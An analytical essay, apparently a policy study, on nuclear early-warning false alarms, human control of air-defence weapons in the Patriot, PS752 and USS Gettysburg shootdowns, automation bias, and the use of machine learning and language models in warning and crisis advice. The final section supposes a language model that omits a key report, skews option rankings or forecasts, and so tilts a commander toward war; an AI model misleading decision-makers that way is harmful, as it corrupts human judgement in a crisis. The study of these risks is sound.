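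On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Later the display showed 2,020 missiles, and a display at the Pentagon showed 220 as having already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that officers did not believe the numbers because the sensors had detected nothing, the pattern made no sense, and command posts had different figures. The alarm still lasted over half an hour. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. The crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

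Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data. But GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, said the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) was also critical in its minute-by-minute reconstruction of 3 June. NORAD reported "all clear" three minutes after the first false missiles appeared. Yet 24 minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. Hart and Goldwater said the conference was meant to end the incident and inform everyone. The website's interpretation is that officers were following checklists that did not cover an untrustworthy display.

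On another day, it might also have been less clear that the sensors had detected no attack. The National Security Archive summarises an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that officers could have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. A missile test at the same time was a realistic possibility. In March 1980, less than three months before the June alarms, the Soviet Union had fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Brzezinski that the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

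### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported an American missile launch from the direction of Montana, then more launches, up to five in total. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out a probable cause of the false alarm. The sun, the missile fields and the satellite had lined up, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet Union had introduced the satellites that year to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to as much as 30.

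Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite command centre, judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was relying on his view of American strategy, since no second sensor had yet ruled out an attack. The same reasoning would not have helped with the American alarms, which showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Neither Forden and colleagues nor the later accounts discussed here reliably establish how long the alarm lasted.

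Sources dispute how much Petrov's judgement mattered, though not the judgement itself. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) disagrees. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed it before anyone acted. The Soviet Union had also built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On this account, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and no missile would have been launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

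The argument is persuasive about Soviet plans but weaker about what frightened leaders might have done. Forden and colleagues, who include one of the same experts on Soviet forces, thought it unclear what launch arrangements were in place that night. Petrov did not know what would follow if he confirmed the alarm.

### Checks that share as little as possible

False alarms are easier to catch when a warning system's sensors work on different physical principles. American satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to a satellite, but it leaves no radar track. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, a mistake an infrared satellite would not have made. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added another infrared satellite to watch the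 American missile fields from a different angle. That would deal with reflections, but not with a flaw common to both infrared sensors.

The data used for each check also need to stay separate all the way to the operator's screen. In June 1980 the satellites and radars worked correctly, but the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages was faulty. Officers elsewhere could detect the error because some of the sensors also sent data directly to their command posts. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so NORAD's staff could not see what had alarmed the other command posts. The Pentagon later added a display of outgoing messages at NORAD and kept a voice line open between the command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

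A sensor that detects nothing is evidence that no attack is under way only if the sensor is working. Brown could reassure Carter in 1979 partly because the satellites and radars were known to be working. In a war, they may be jammed or destroyed. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (SIPRI, 2025) note that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against a Russian early-warning radar, and that American warning satellites serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A government that loses such a sensor should not treat the missing data as an all-clear or as proof that a nuclear attack has begun.

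Even fully independent sensors cannot always show whether an alarm signals a real attack. When the Soviet Union fired missiles for training in March 1980, a satellite and a radar could both have correctly detected a launch. Officers needed to track the missiles for longer to learn where they were going.

#### Keeping test data out

After the 1979 alarm, the Pentagon barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. It then spent $16 million on a separate test centre. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the simulated attack had reached the live displays, but physical separation removed the path without engineers having to find it. Separation has to cover fault-finding as well as training. The second engine start in June 1980 happened because NORAD was looking for a fault on equipment still connected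 to the bomber force's displays.

Test messages should also use a different format from warnings. NORAD replaced the strings of zeros in its test messages with a format that carried no missile count, so a corrupted test message could no longer look like a warning of attack. For A's boats, this would mean sending practice targets in message types that the live weapons cannot read. Labeling a message "exercise" is weaker protection because a fault or a tired technician can remove the label.

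#### Stating confidence and its basis

The June displays showed a missile count but not where it came from. A more useful warning would have reported that a computer message indicated 200 missiles, but that the satellites and radars were working and had detected none. Such a warning lists the sensors that should have detected an attack and did not, and an officer can act on it without knowing how the computers work.

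A single percentage can mislead even when it is accurate. If an officer tells the president that the system is "99 per cent reliable", the president may hear that an attack is 99 per cent certain, when the true figure on a calm day might be 1 per cent. The warning staff could instead report how strongly the evidence favours an attack, such as the factor of 990, and leave the prior odds to people who follow the political situation. This also prevents double counting, in which the warning staff raise their estimate because relations are tense and the president then raises it again for the same reason.

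Hart and Goldwater also recommended that one command decide whether an attack is under way and another manage the response, because a commander whose bombers may be destroyed on the ground has a strong reason to treat a doubtful warning as real. The senators found nobody who disagreed, but little formal study of the question.

### Letting an alarm trigger only reversible steps

The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 could switch them off again. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter why the crews had to react to such a doubtful warning. In the 1950s and 1960s, some bombers flew with nuclear weapons around the clock. Better warning later allowed them to wait on the ground, but they could be destroyed there unless their crews responded to every alarm, however unlikely it was to be real. It was reasonable to accept a few mistaken engine starts in order to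 keep nuclear weapons out of the air on ordinary days.

A navy can arrange its own responses in the same way, with stronger evidence needed for acts that are harder to undo. For A's ships near the shoal, the steps might be these:

| Evidence | Steps that A's ships may take |
|---|---|
| One sensor reports a launch | Check the other sensors, call the captain, turn the uncrewed boats away and make missile defence ready |
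| Two sensors with no shared equipment agree | Spread the ships out, shoot down any missile that comes within range and contact B's commander |
| A missile hits, or a crew sees the attack | Return fire if an officer approves |

Twelve boats that run the same recognition software count as one sensor in this table, even if they all report the launch. The second row includes shooting down a missile, which nobody can undo, but doing so by mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. If a missile will arrive before a second sensor can confirm it, the ship's automatic defence has to act on the first row's evidence alone.

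Reversible steps can still frighten an opponent. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, go on alert themselves and set off a chain reaction. An American official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good. The safest first steps are therefore those the other side cannot see or will recognise as defensive. A boat that turns away from B's frigate is easier to recognise as defensive than one that speeds up to disperse. Fighters and command aircraft also have limited fuel, so a step that is reversible at first can create a new deadline.

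Each step also needs a clear end. On 6 June the duty officers' conference closed after four minutes, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13. An alert that outlasts its cause leaves crews ready to respond to the next false signal. But frequent alerts may also teach people to ignore them. Brown promised Carter that he would not let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one, but the only lasting remedy is to have fewer false alarms.

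#### Making room for a decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. If a satellite detects it almost at once but radar can confirm it only 15 minutes before impact, a leader who waits for the radar loses about half the available time. If sending and carrying out an order takes another 5 minutes, 10 remain for the decision. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could leave almost no time. According to the memoir that recounts Brzezinski's night call, the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

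Faster computers can add to a leader's time to decide only if the leader gets the minutes they save. If a new system delivers its warning two minutes sooner and the armed forces set the decision deadline two minutes earlier, the leader gains no time to think. Governments can also save time by removing unnecessary steps between the warning centre and the leader, or by rehearsing the call so that it starts with the evidence instead of a list of strike options.

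### Machine learning in early warning

Machine learning could reduce false alarms, which is the most valuable improvement to a single sensor according to the arithmetic. Warning centres have plenty of data for training models. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months, most of them about physical events that the sensors had detected, and Forden and colleagues noted that Russia had built up a large record of natural phenomena by 2000. A model trained on such records might have learned to recognise sunlight on high clouds. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better.

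The main risk is that there are no records of real attacks to train a model on. Horowitz points out that developers would have to use simulated attacks, which makes an accident or a hidden flaw more likely. CNAS warned in 2021 that such systems tend to be unreliable when their training data are inadequate or when conditions differ from those they were built for. Models still have no real attacks to learn from, although AI has improved enormously since then. Engineers can measure how often a model gives false alarms by replaying years of recorded data, but they can measure its detection rate only on simulated attacks based on their own idea of what a real one would look like.

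A model trained on simulated attacks could have made the false alarm of November 1979 worse. The false data came from a simulated attack, so a model trained on the same simulator would probably have classified it as an almost perfect example of an attack and reported a confident confirmation, even though there were no missiles. The remedy is to build the test scenarios separately from the model's training scenarios, and to keep at least one check that responds only to physical signals.

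Training can also distort the confidence a model reports. Suppose half the examples in its training data are attacks, and it reports 99 per cent confidence that a new case is an attack. Even if that figure is right for the training data, it is right in use only if attacks are as common as quiet days. With the calm-day odds of 1 in 100,000, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Developers can correct for this, but only with an estimate of how likely an attack is, and officers should be able to see and change that estimate.

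The errors of 1980 were easy to recognise because random 2s made the missile counts jump about and differ between command posts. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces asks what would have happened if the officers had been looking at an assessment generated by sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its conclusion. An assessment that fitted the faulty data into a plausible account would also have hidden the inconsistencies that revealed the fault. Officers therefore need to see the raw sensor readings next to any such assessment, especially since automation bias makes a polished one harder to doubt.

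In a SIPRI study mainly about AI outside nuclear systems, Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from inferences about intentions based on actions. Software may be good at the first and still fail at the second. Engineers can compare predicted and actual impact points after every test launch, but they have no comparable record of leaders who were about to order a nuclear attack. A warning centre could therefore use machine learning to distinguish reflections from rocket flames and to project trajectories, while keeping estimates of the opponent's intentions out of the alarm.

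An opponent could also try to deceive the model with false signals or hack it. Horowitz worries that governments that trust the software completely may employ fewer watch officers or remove them from the process. The savings would be small next to the cost of a warning system, and the officers are one of the few checks that do not run on its software. SIPRI recommends training users to compare several sources and challenge the software's recommendations.

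### When waiting could cost the forces

The strongest military argument against this caution is that a real attack may destroy a government's forces while leaders check the warning, leaving it nothing to respond with. Hart and Goldwater acknowledged that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the radars and command posts soon after launch, which makes the first few minutes very valuable. An opponent who expects the government always to wait for proof may also be more tempted to attack.

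Whether to act on a warning that may be false depends on how much of the force would survive an attack. In the shoal example, an alarm in a crisis could raise the chance that B is about to fire to 50 per cent. That is well above A's 22 per cent threshold for firing first, but below the 67 per cent threshold that applies if A's boats are better protected. Protecting the boats lets the commander wait for better evidence, even though it doesn't improve the sensor.

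Nuclear forces can gain time in the same way. A state whose submarines or mobile missiles would survive an attack can wait until it detects nuclear explosions, which faulty software or sunlight on clouds cannot produce. If the attack were real, the state would lose some weapons and many lives, but launching sooner would not stop the incoming missiles. SIPRI notes that France has no policy of launching on warning, and that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. It also lists Russia and the United States among the states that can launch within minutes, so the slower Soviet plans of 1983 are a poor guide to current Russian practice.

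This answer works less well for states with small forces. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable as conventional weapons improve. Such states can hide or move their launchers, but a rival may see new mobile missiles as preparation for an attack. Surviving weapons are also of little use if no leader or communications link survives to control them.

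At sea, A can wait to see whether a warning is real with less risk to its sailors if it keeps uncrewed boats ahead of its crewed frigate. If B's missile hits one of the boats, A loses some equipment and learns for certain that the attack was real. A's commander can accept that loss to avoid starting a war over a false radar track, provided that A has enough other boats to keep fighting.

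## Giving the operator a real chance to intervene

An officer who waits for better evidence must be able to get it, understand it and act on it. In 2003, 2020 and 2024, missile crews shot down friendly or civilian aircraft when they could have held their fire. Official investigators have reconstructed these cases in enough detail to show what the crews lacked.

### What control requires

According to Scharre, effective control of an autonomous system means that the operator can predict how it will behave, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it fails. An officer who approves or stops attacks needs at least five things to do this.

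| Condition | A question A's navy could ask about its frigate |
|---|---|
| Time | In a drill, how many seconds does an officer need to reach a considered answer? |
| Independent information | Can the officer check the software's label against a source the software does not process? |
| Understanding | Does the officer know what the label rests on, and what the system will do next if nobody touches it? |
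| Authority to refuse | What happened to the last officer who refused to fire and was wrong? |
| Spare attention | What else does the officer have to do in the busiest ten minutes of a watch? |

These conditions depend on each other. Suppose an officer has 40 seconds to judge one incoming track. The officer needs 5 seconds to read the alert, 15 to check it against a second radar, 15 to ask another ship, and 5 to give the order, which uses all 40 seconds. An officer who skips both checks needs only 10 seconds, but is then only repeating the software's output. If each of the five conditions held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 59 per cent of the time.

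Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on American air defences for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in his experience officials often considered the rule satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

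The Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse. When the US Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, crews were told not to use the automatic mode. Hawley recalls that the army became complacent after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

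On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot missile crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired, killing both of the Tornado's airmen.

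The British board of inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. That period includes the missile's flight, so it does not necessarily contradict a shorter estimate of the time the crew had to decide.

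The crew also had little information besides the label. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes in use, and the Tornado's own IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, although the board thought it should have matched the threat from Iraq. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, so following the rules did not protect against faults in them.

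In the second accident, on 2 April, an order to ready the launchers triggered the automatic shot that killed the F/A-18 pilot. Hawley writes that a tactical director at battalion headquarters, one level above the battery that fired, gave the order without meaning to fire. An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

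Agreement between units did not prevent the mistake. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that two Patriot batteries and an air-defence headquarters all took the jet for an Iraqi missile. But the headquarters had heard of the missile from the first battery, and both batteries used the same type of equipment, so the three identifications were not independent. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference.

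The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If Patriot had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 5,000, it would have made about eight such errors, nearly as many as there were real missiles. Its largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and the board wanted operators to have more control. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an army briefing went further and recommended manual operation.

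### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq that night, and its troops were expecting a counter-strike, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. The main errors behind the shootdown were in how people set up and used the weapon.

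The unit moved at 4.54 that morning, according to FlightGlobal's summary of the inquiry by Iran's Civil Aviation Organisation. The crew did not realign the system with north afterwards. Iran first put the resulting error at 107 degrees, and later analyses use 105. The airliner was climbing away from the airport to the south-east, but the unit's crew thought it was approaching from the south-west, according to the defence publisher Janes.

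The crew tried to report the target to a coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the recordings indicate that the centre never received the message. The centre had cleared the same flight for take-off minutes earlier and might have recognised the mistake. GBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) reports that the operator then failed to recognise the target as an airliner and fired without the order that Iranian procedure required. The aircraft had been in the air for about five minutes, according to AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020).

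The crew had a chance to find the alignment error before the airliner took off. Four other flights left the same airport between 5.00 and 5.39. Any that the unit tracked would have appeared to come from a direction where there was no airport. Canadian investigators concluded in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that the crew should have noticed the error in the six hours after the unit deployed. Iran's account leaves much less time, because it dates the error to the move at 4.54. On either account, it would have helped to compare the radar picture with an object whose position the crew knew, such as a scheduled airliner. A crew can make this check after every move, before anyone enables the weapon.

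An unanswered message to the coordination centre is harder to deal with. A launcher could refuse to fire until it received a code from the centre, which would make the approval rule impossible to ignore. But an attacker could then disarm the unit by cutting the link. One compromise is to let a unit without a link fire only at objects flying much faster than a climbing airliner. This would leave it unable to stop slow drones and some cruise missiles. A government might accept that risk near a civilian airport but not near a missile base.

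Some of this account is uncertain because it depends heavily on what Iran disclosed. The Canadian team noted in *Operator Action #1* that Iran had not given enough information to establish the coordination centre's location or its role in the chain of command. FlightGlobal also found it unclear why the operator fired at this flight rather than one of the earlier four.

### The USS Gettysburg

On 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after American strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which takes its timeline from the navy's investigation, gives the time of both launches as between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. GMT. The first crew ejected before a missile destroyed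 their jet, and the other missile passed just behind the second jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for the watch took almost five minutes to order the ship to cease fire. By then both missiles had long since hit or missed, but the delay would have mattered a great deal if the ship had kept firing.

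The mistake had been developing for hours. Link 16, the data network that shows ships and aircraft where friendly forces are, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed. They believed all friendly aircraft had already returned, labelled the two jets "unknown", and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

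The cruiser had also sailed with the rest of its group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake partly to a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup". Crew members missed warning signs or did not voice concerns, and they relied too much on the ship's technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

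Public accounts do not state how many seconds the captain had. Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander, has estimated that crews in the Red Sea may have less than 20 seconds to respond to an air threat, according to Forces News. His estimate is general, but it suggests that anyone aboard could have checked very little once the alarm began, so the crew needed to know about the IFF fault well before then.

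A missing IFF reply is strong evidence of an enemy only when the equipment works. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft fly a similar path for every enemy missile, and one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply to a working system. An object that does not reply is then a missile about 83 per cent of the time. If the ship's equipment is down, it receives no replies at all, and the chance that a given object is a missile falls to about 5 per cent. The screen should distinguish "no reply" from "unable to ask". That distinction would also have helped the Patriot crew, who had not loaded one set of codes.

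In an MIT thesis on the Tornado, McCarthy uses the theory that accidents tend to happen when the operator's mental picture of a system no longer matches its real state. This theory explains all three cases quite well. The Gettysburg's crew believed that the jets had landed and that the IFF equipment worked, and the Iranian crew believed that their radar was pointing the right way. McCarthy also argues that blaming operators makes it harder to learn from accidents. The navy removed the Gettysburg's captain, but a new captain would not have fixed the IFF problem, which the navy also found on other ships. It has since spent over $55 million correcting software faults in its ships' combat systems.

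Operators can also hold a false belief despite accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they read. A graph of the aircraft's altitude over the past minute would be harder to misread than a number that keeps changing.

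### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews trusted their equipment too much. Accidents cannot show how common that error is, because investigators rarely study days when nothing goes wrong. Experiments can compare people who receive good advice with people who receive bad advice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of these experiments with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most. The result fits part of the trust curve that Horowitz later applied to nuclear forces. It also suggests that a short introductory course could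 make a crew more prone to automation bias than no course at all. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect could be quite different on a warship.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received unaltered advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

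The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient on paper is very different from identifying a missile. But the doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, or about 12 minutes each, while the Patriot crew had about one minute. The doctors were also working in their own profession and had learned that AI makes mistakes. General warnings about AI, even in a fairly long course, are evidently not enough to make people catch its errors.

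### Long watches and fading skill

People also find it very hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. After the Patriot accidents, an American general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

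Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people who only monitor a machine to stay vigilant for long. They notice problems later and take longer to step in, because they must first work out what is happening. Over months, they also lose the skill to do the task themselves. Hawley bases this on long experience and on earlier research, mostly about other kinds of automation, and gives no measurements of Patriot crews.

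A navy can shorten each person's turn at the screen, but it also has to give officers something to do there. On A's frigate, an officer could classify each slow-moving contact before seeing the software's answer. This would keep the officer in practice and provide a judgement that the software had not influenced. It would also take time, so it suits fishing boats ten kilometres away much better than missiles.

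Personnel policy also matters. Hawley found in 2017 that Patriot operators still did not stay in the job long enough to become really proficient. The army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but the courses were not much longer than before. Similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

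### Setting up the console and the watch

#### Displays

Each alert should list the reasons for the software's classification and the evidence against it. For an aircraft like the one the Gettysburg shot down, the screen might show that the object is approaching at low altitude, that the ship cannot currently receive IFF replies, and that friendly jets are due back from the same direction. The alert should also state what will happen if the officer does nothing. With that information, the Patriot director in 2003 would have known that switching to "ready" would cause the system to fire.

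Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that displays meant to explain AI can add complexity and so weaken human control. A's navy could limit an urgent alert to three lines, starting with the strongest evidence against the system's classification, and show the details only when officers have more time to decide. It should then test whether officers using the display reject more wrong classifications, because they may like a display that does not help them.

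#### Starting in the less automated mode

A watch should normally begin in the less automated mode. An officer who has been approving individual shots already knows which aircraft are nearby, and can switch to automatic with one order when a large attack begins. Switching out of automatic is harder, because an officer who has only been monitoring has to work out which aircraft are nearby while the weapon is firing.

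The ship also needs a rule for when to switch to automatic mode, such as when more than two missiles are approaching at once. Without a rule, officers may choose that mode because it is convenient. The army's original guidance for Patriot lost its influence after the 1991 war, so a navy should review how often its ships use automatic mode and why.

#### Staffing

The number of boats an officer can supervise depends on how often the boats need a decision. Suppose that, on average, each of A's twelve boats raises a question every 30 minutes and each question takes an officer about 2 minutes. One officer would be busy 80 per cent of the time. If the questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 8 minutes before the officer starts on a question. With six boats, the wait falls to 80 seconds.

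A crisis would be worse than these averages suggest, because one event near the shoal could trigger queries from all twelve boats at once. Staffing should therefore be based on the busiest minutes, or the boats should have a safe action to take while they wait, such as turning away. A second officer shortens the queue but provides an independent check only if that officer uses different information, for example by talking directly to the aircraft controllers.

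#### Authority to refuse

Junior sailors are often the first to notice a contradiction, and they need a quick way to act on it. A's captain could let anyone on the watch call a 10-second hold on an attack. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in that time, so the captain would have to suspend this right while the ship itself was under attack. When nearby aircraft might be friendly, a question such as "Have all our jets landed?" is usually worth a 10-second delay.

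Sailors will use their right to call a hold only if they do not expect to be punished for being wrong. The captain can reassure them by thanking people for mistaken holds in drills and by reviewing the reasons for each hold as well as its result.

#### Training with planted errors

If the software is wrong once in 1,000 classifications, an officer may work for months without seeing a mistake and reasonably come to expect none. Instructors can plant errors much more often in a simulator, perhaps in one classification in 20. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases and criticises the pre-2003 courses for drilling crews in routine procedures. The planted errors should resemble real failures, such as an IFF outage that nobody has reported or a radar pointing the wrong way.

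Officers who see too many planted errors may stop trusting software that is usually right, so they also need sessions with realistic error rates. Nobody should plant false targets on a console connected to live weapons, because a sailor might fire at one or dismiss a real missile as part of the exercise.

#### Measuring how often officers overrule the software

The share of recommendations that officers overrule is weak evidence by itself of how well they catch the software's errors. Suppose the software recommends an attack 1,000 times in a set of exercises and is wrong 50 times. Two officers could each overrule it 50 times, yet one could catch all 50 errors and the other none.

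| Who decides | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 50 |
| Officer X | 40 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 20 |
| Officer Y | 5 of 50 | 45 of 950 | 90 |

Both officers have an overrule rate of 5 per cent, but X removes most of the mistakes while Y nearly doubles them. The navy therefore needs the figures in both middle columns. It also needs enough test cases. If an officer catches 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80 per cent, the true catch rate could easily be 70 or 90 per cent.

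On real patrols the navy may never learn whether an officer was right, especially if a contact disappears. Reviewers can compare the recorded data with what other ships and aircraft knew at the time, preferably before seeing what the officer decided. A very low overrule rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and only the planted errors can distinguish the two.

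### When approval only adds delay

People make mistakes even with good information and full authority. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team indicated that the enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. It fired on the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos thinks an AI that pointed out contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to decide in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places such as the open ocean.

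The waters around the shoal are less cluttered than a city street, but they contain fishing boats and the crewed ships of a country A does not want to fight. Software might identify B's frigate more reliably than any officer could, but it could not determine whether sinking the frigate is worth a war.

Whether approval helps depends on how accurately the officer judges the software's recommendations and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recommendations to fire are wrong, and the officer catches half of these but also rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones. The officer prevents 5 wrong shots and blocks about 20 right ones. Even if approval causes no delay, it is worthwhile only if a wrong shot does at least four times as much harm as a blocked one. An unprovoked attack on B's frigate easily meets that test, because it could start a war, while A might lose a boat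 by holding fire. The test is not met in a heavy missile attack on a crewed ship with no friendly aircraft nearby, where a blocked shot could kill hundreds of people and a wrong one might waste a missile on debris.

The delay from waiting for human authorisation strengthens the case for automation in a heavy attack. After the second Patriot accident, the US Air Force required the batteries to get specific authorisation from its controllers before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule in effect put Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, but a larger attack could have exposed the troops Patriot was protecting. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, when operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

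The objection is therefore sound for defence against fast, numerous weapons in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft have left. It is much weaker when those aircraft are still present, as they were in 2003, 2020 and 2024, or when waiting would mean losing only a machine. If a navy cannot give an officer the time and information to judge each shot, it should stop counting that officer's approval as a safeguard and set the weapon's operating limits as if nobody were checking its choices.

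## Using AI models to advise on crisis decisions

Software that controls no weapon can still push a crisis towards war by giving bad advice. Military staffs have begun to use large language models for planning. These programs, like the one behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks, and they expect it to include the most advanced AI models.

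### How advice can tilt a decision

Suppose one of B's boats rams one of A's uncrewed boats at night. A's staff have 200 reports to read and an hour to advise their admiral. They could use a language model in four ways:

- **Summarising intelligence.** The model condenses the reports to one page. If it leaves out a radio call in which B's crew reported a steering failure, the admiral reads about an attack.
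- **Ranking options.** The model lists five responses. An admiral in a hurry may consider only the first two, and may never think of a response that is missing from the list.
- **Predicting the opponent.** A forecast that B will back down makes a forceful response look cheap.
- **Drafting orders.** An order to "engage hostile craft" permits far more than an order to "engage the craft that rammed us", and a tired officer might sign either.

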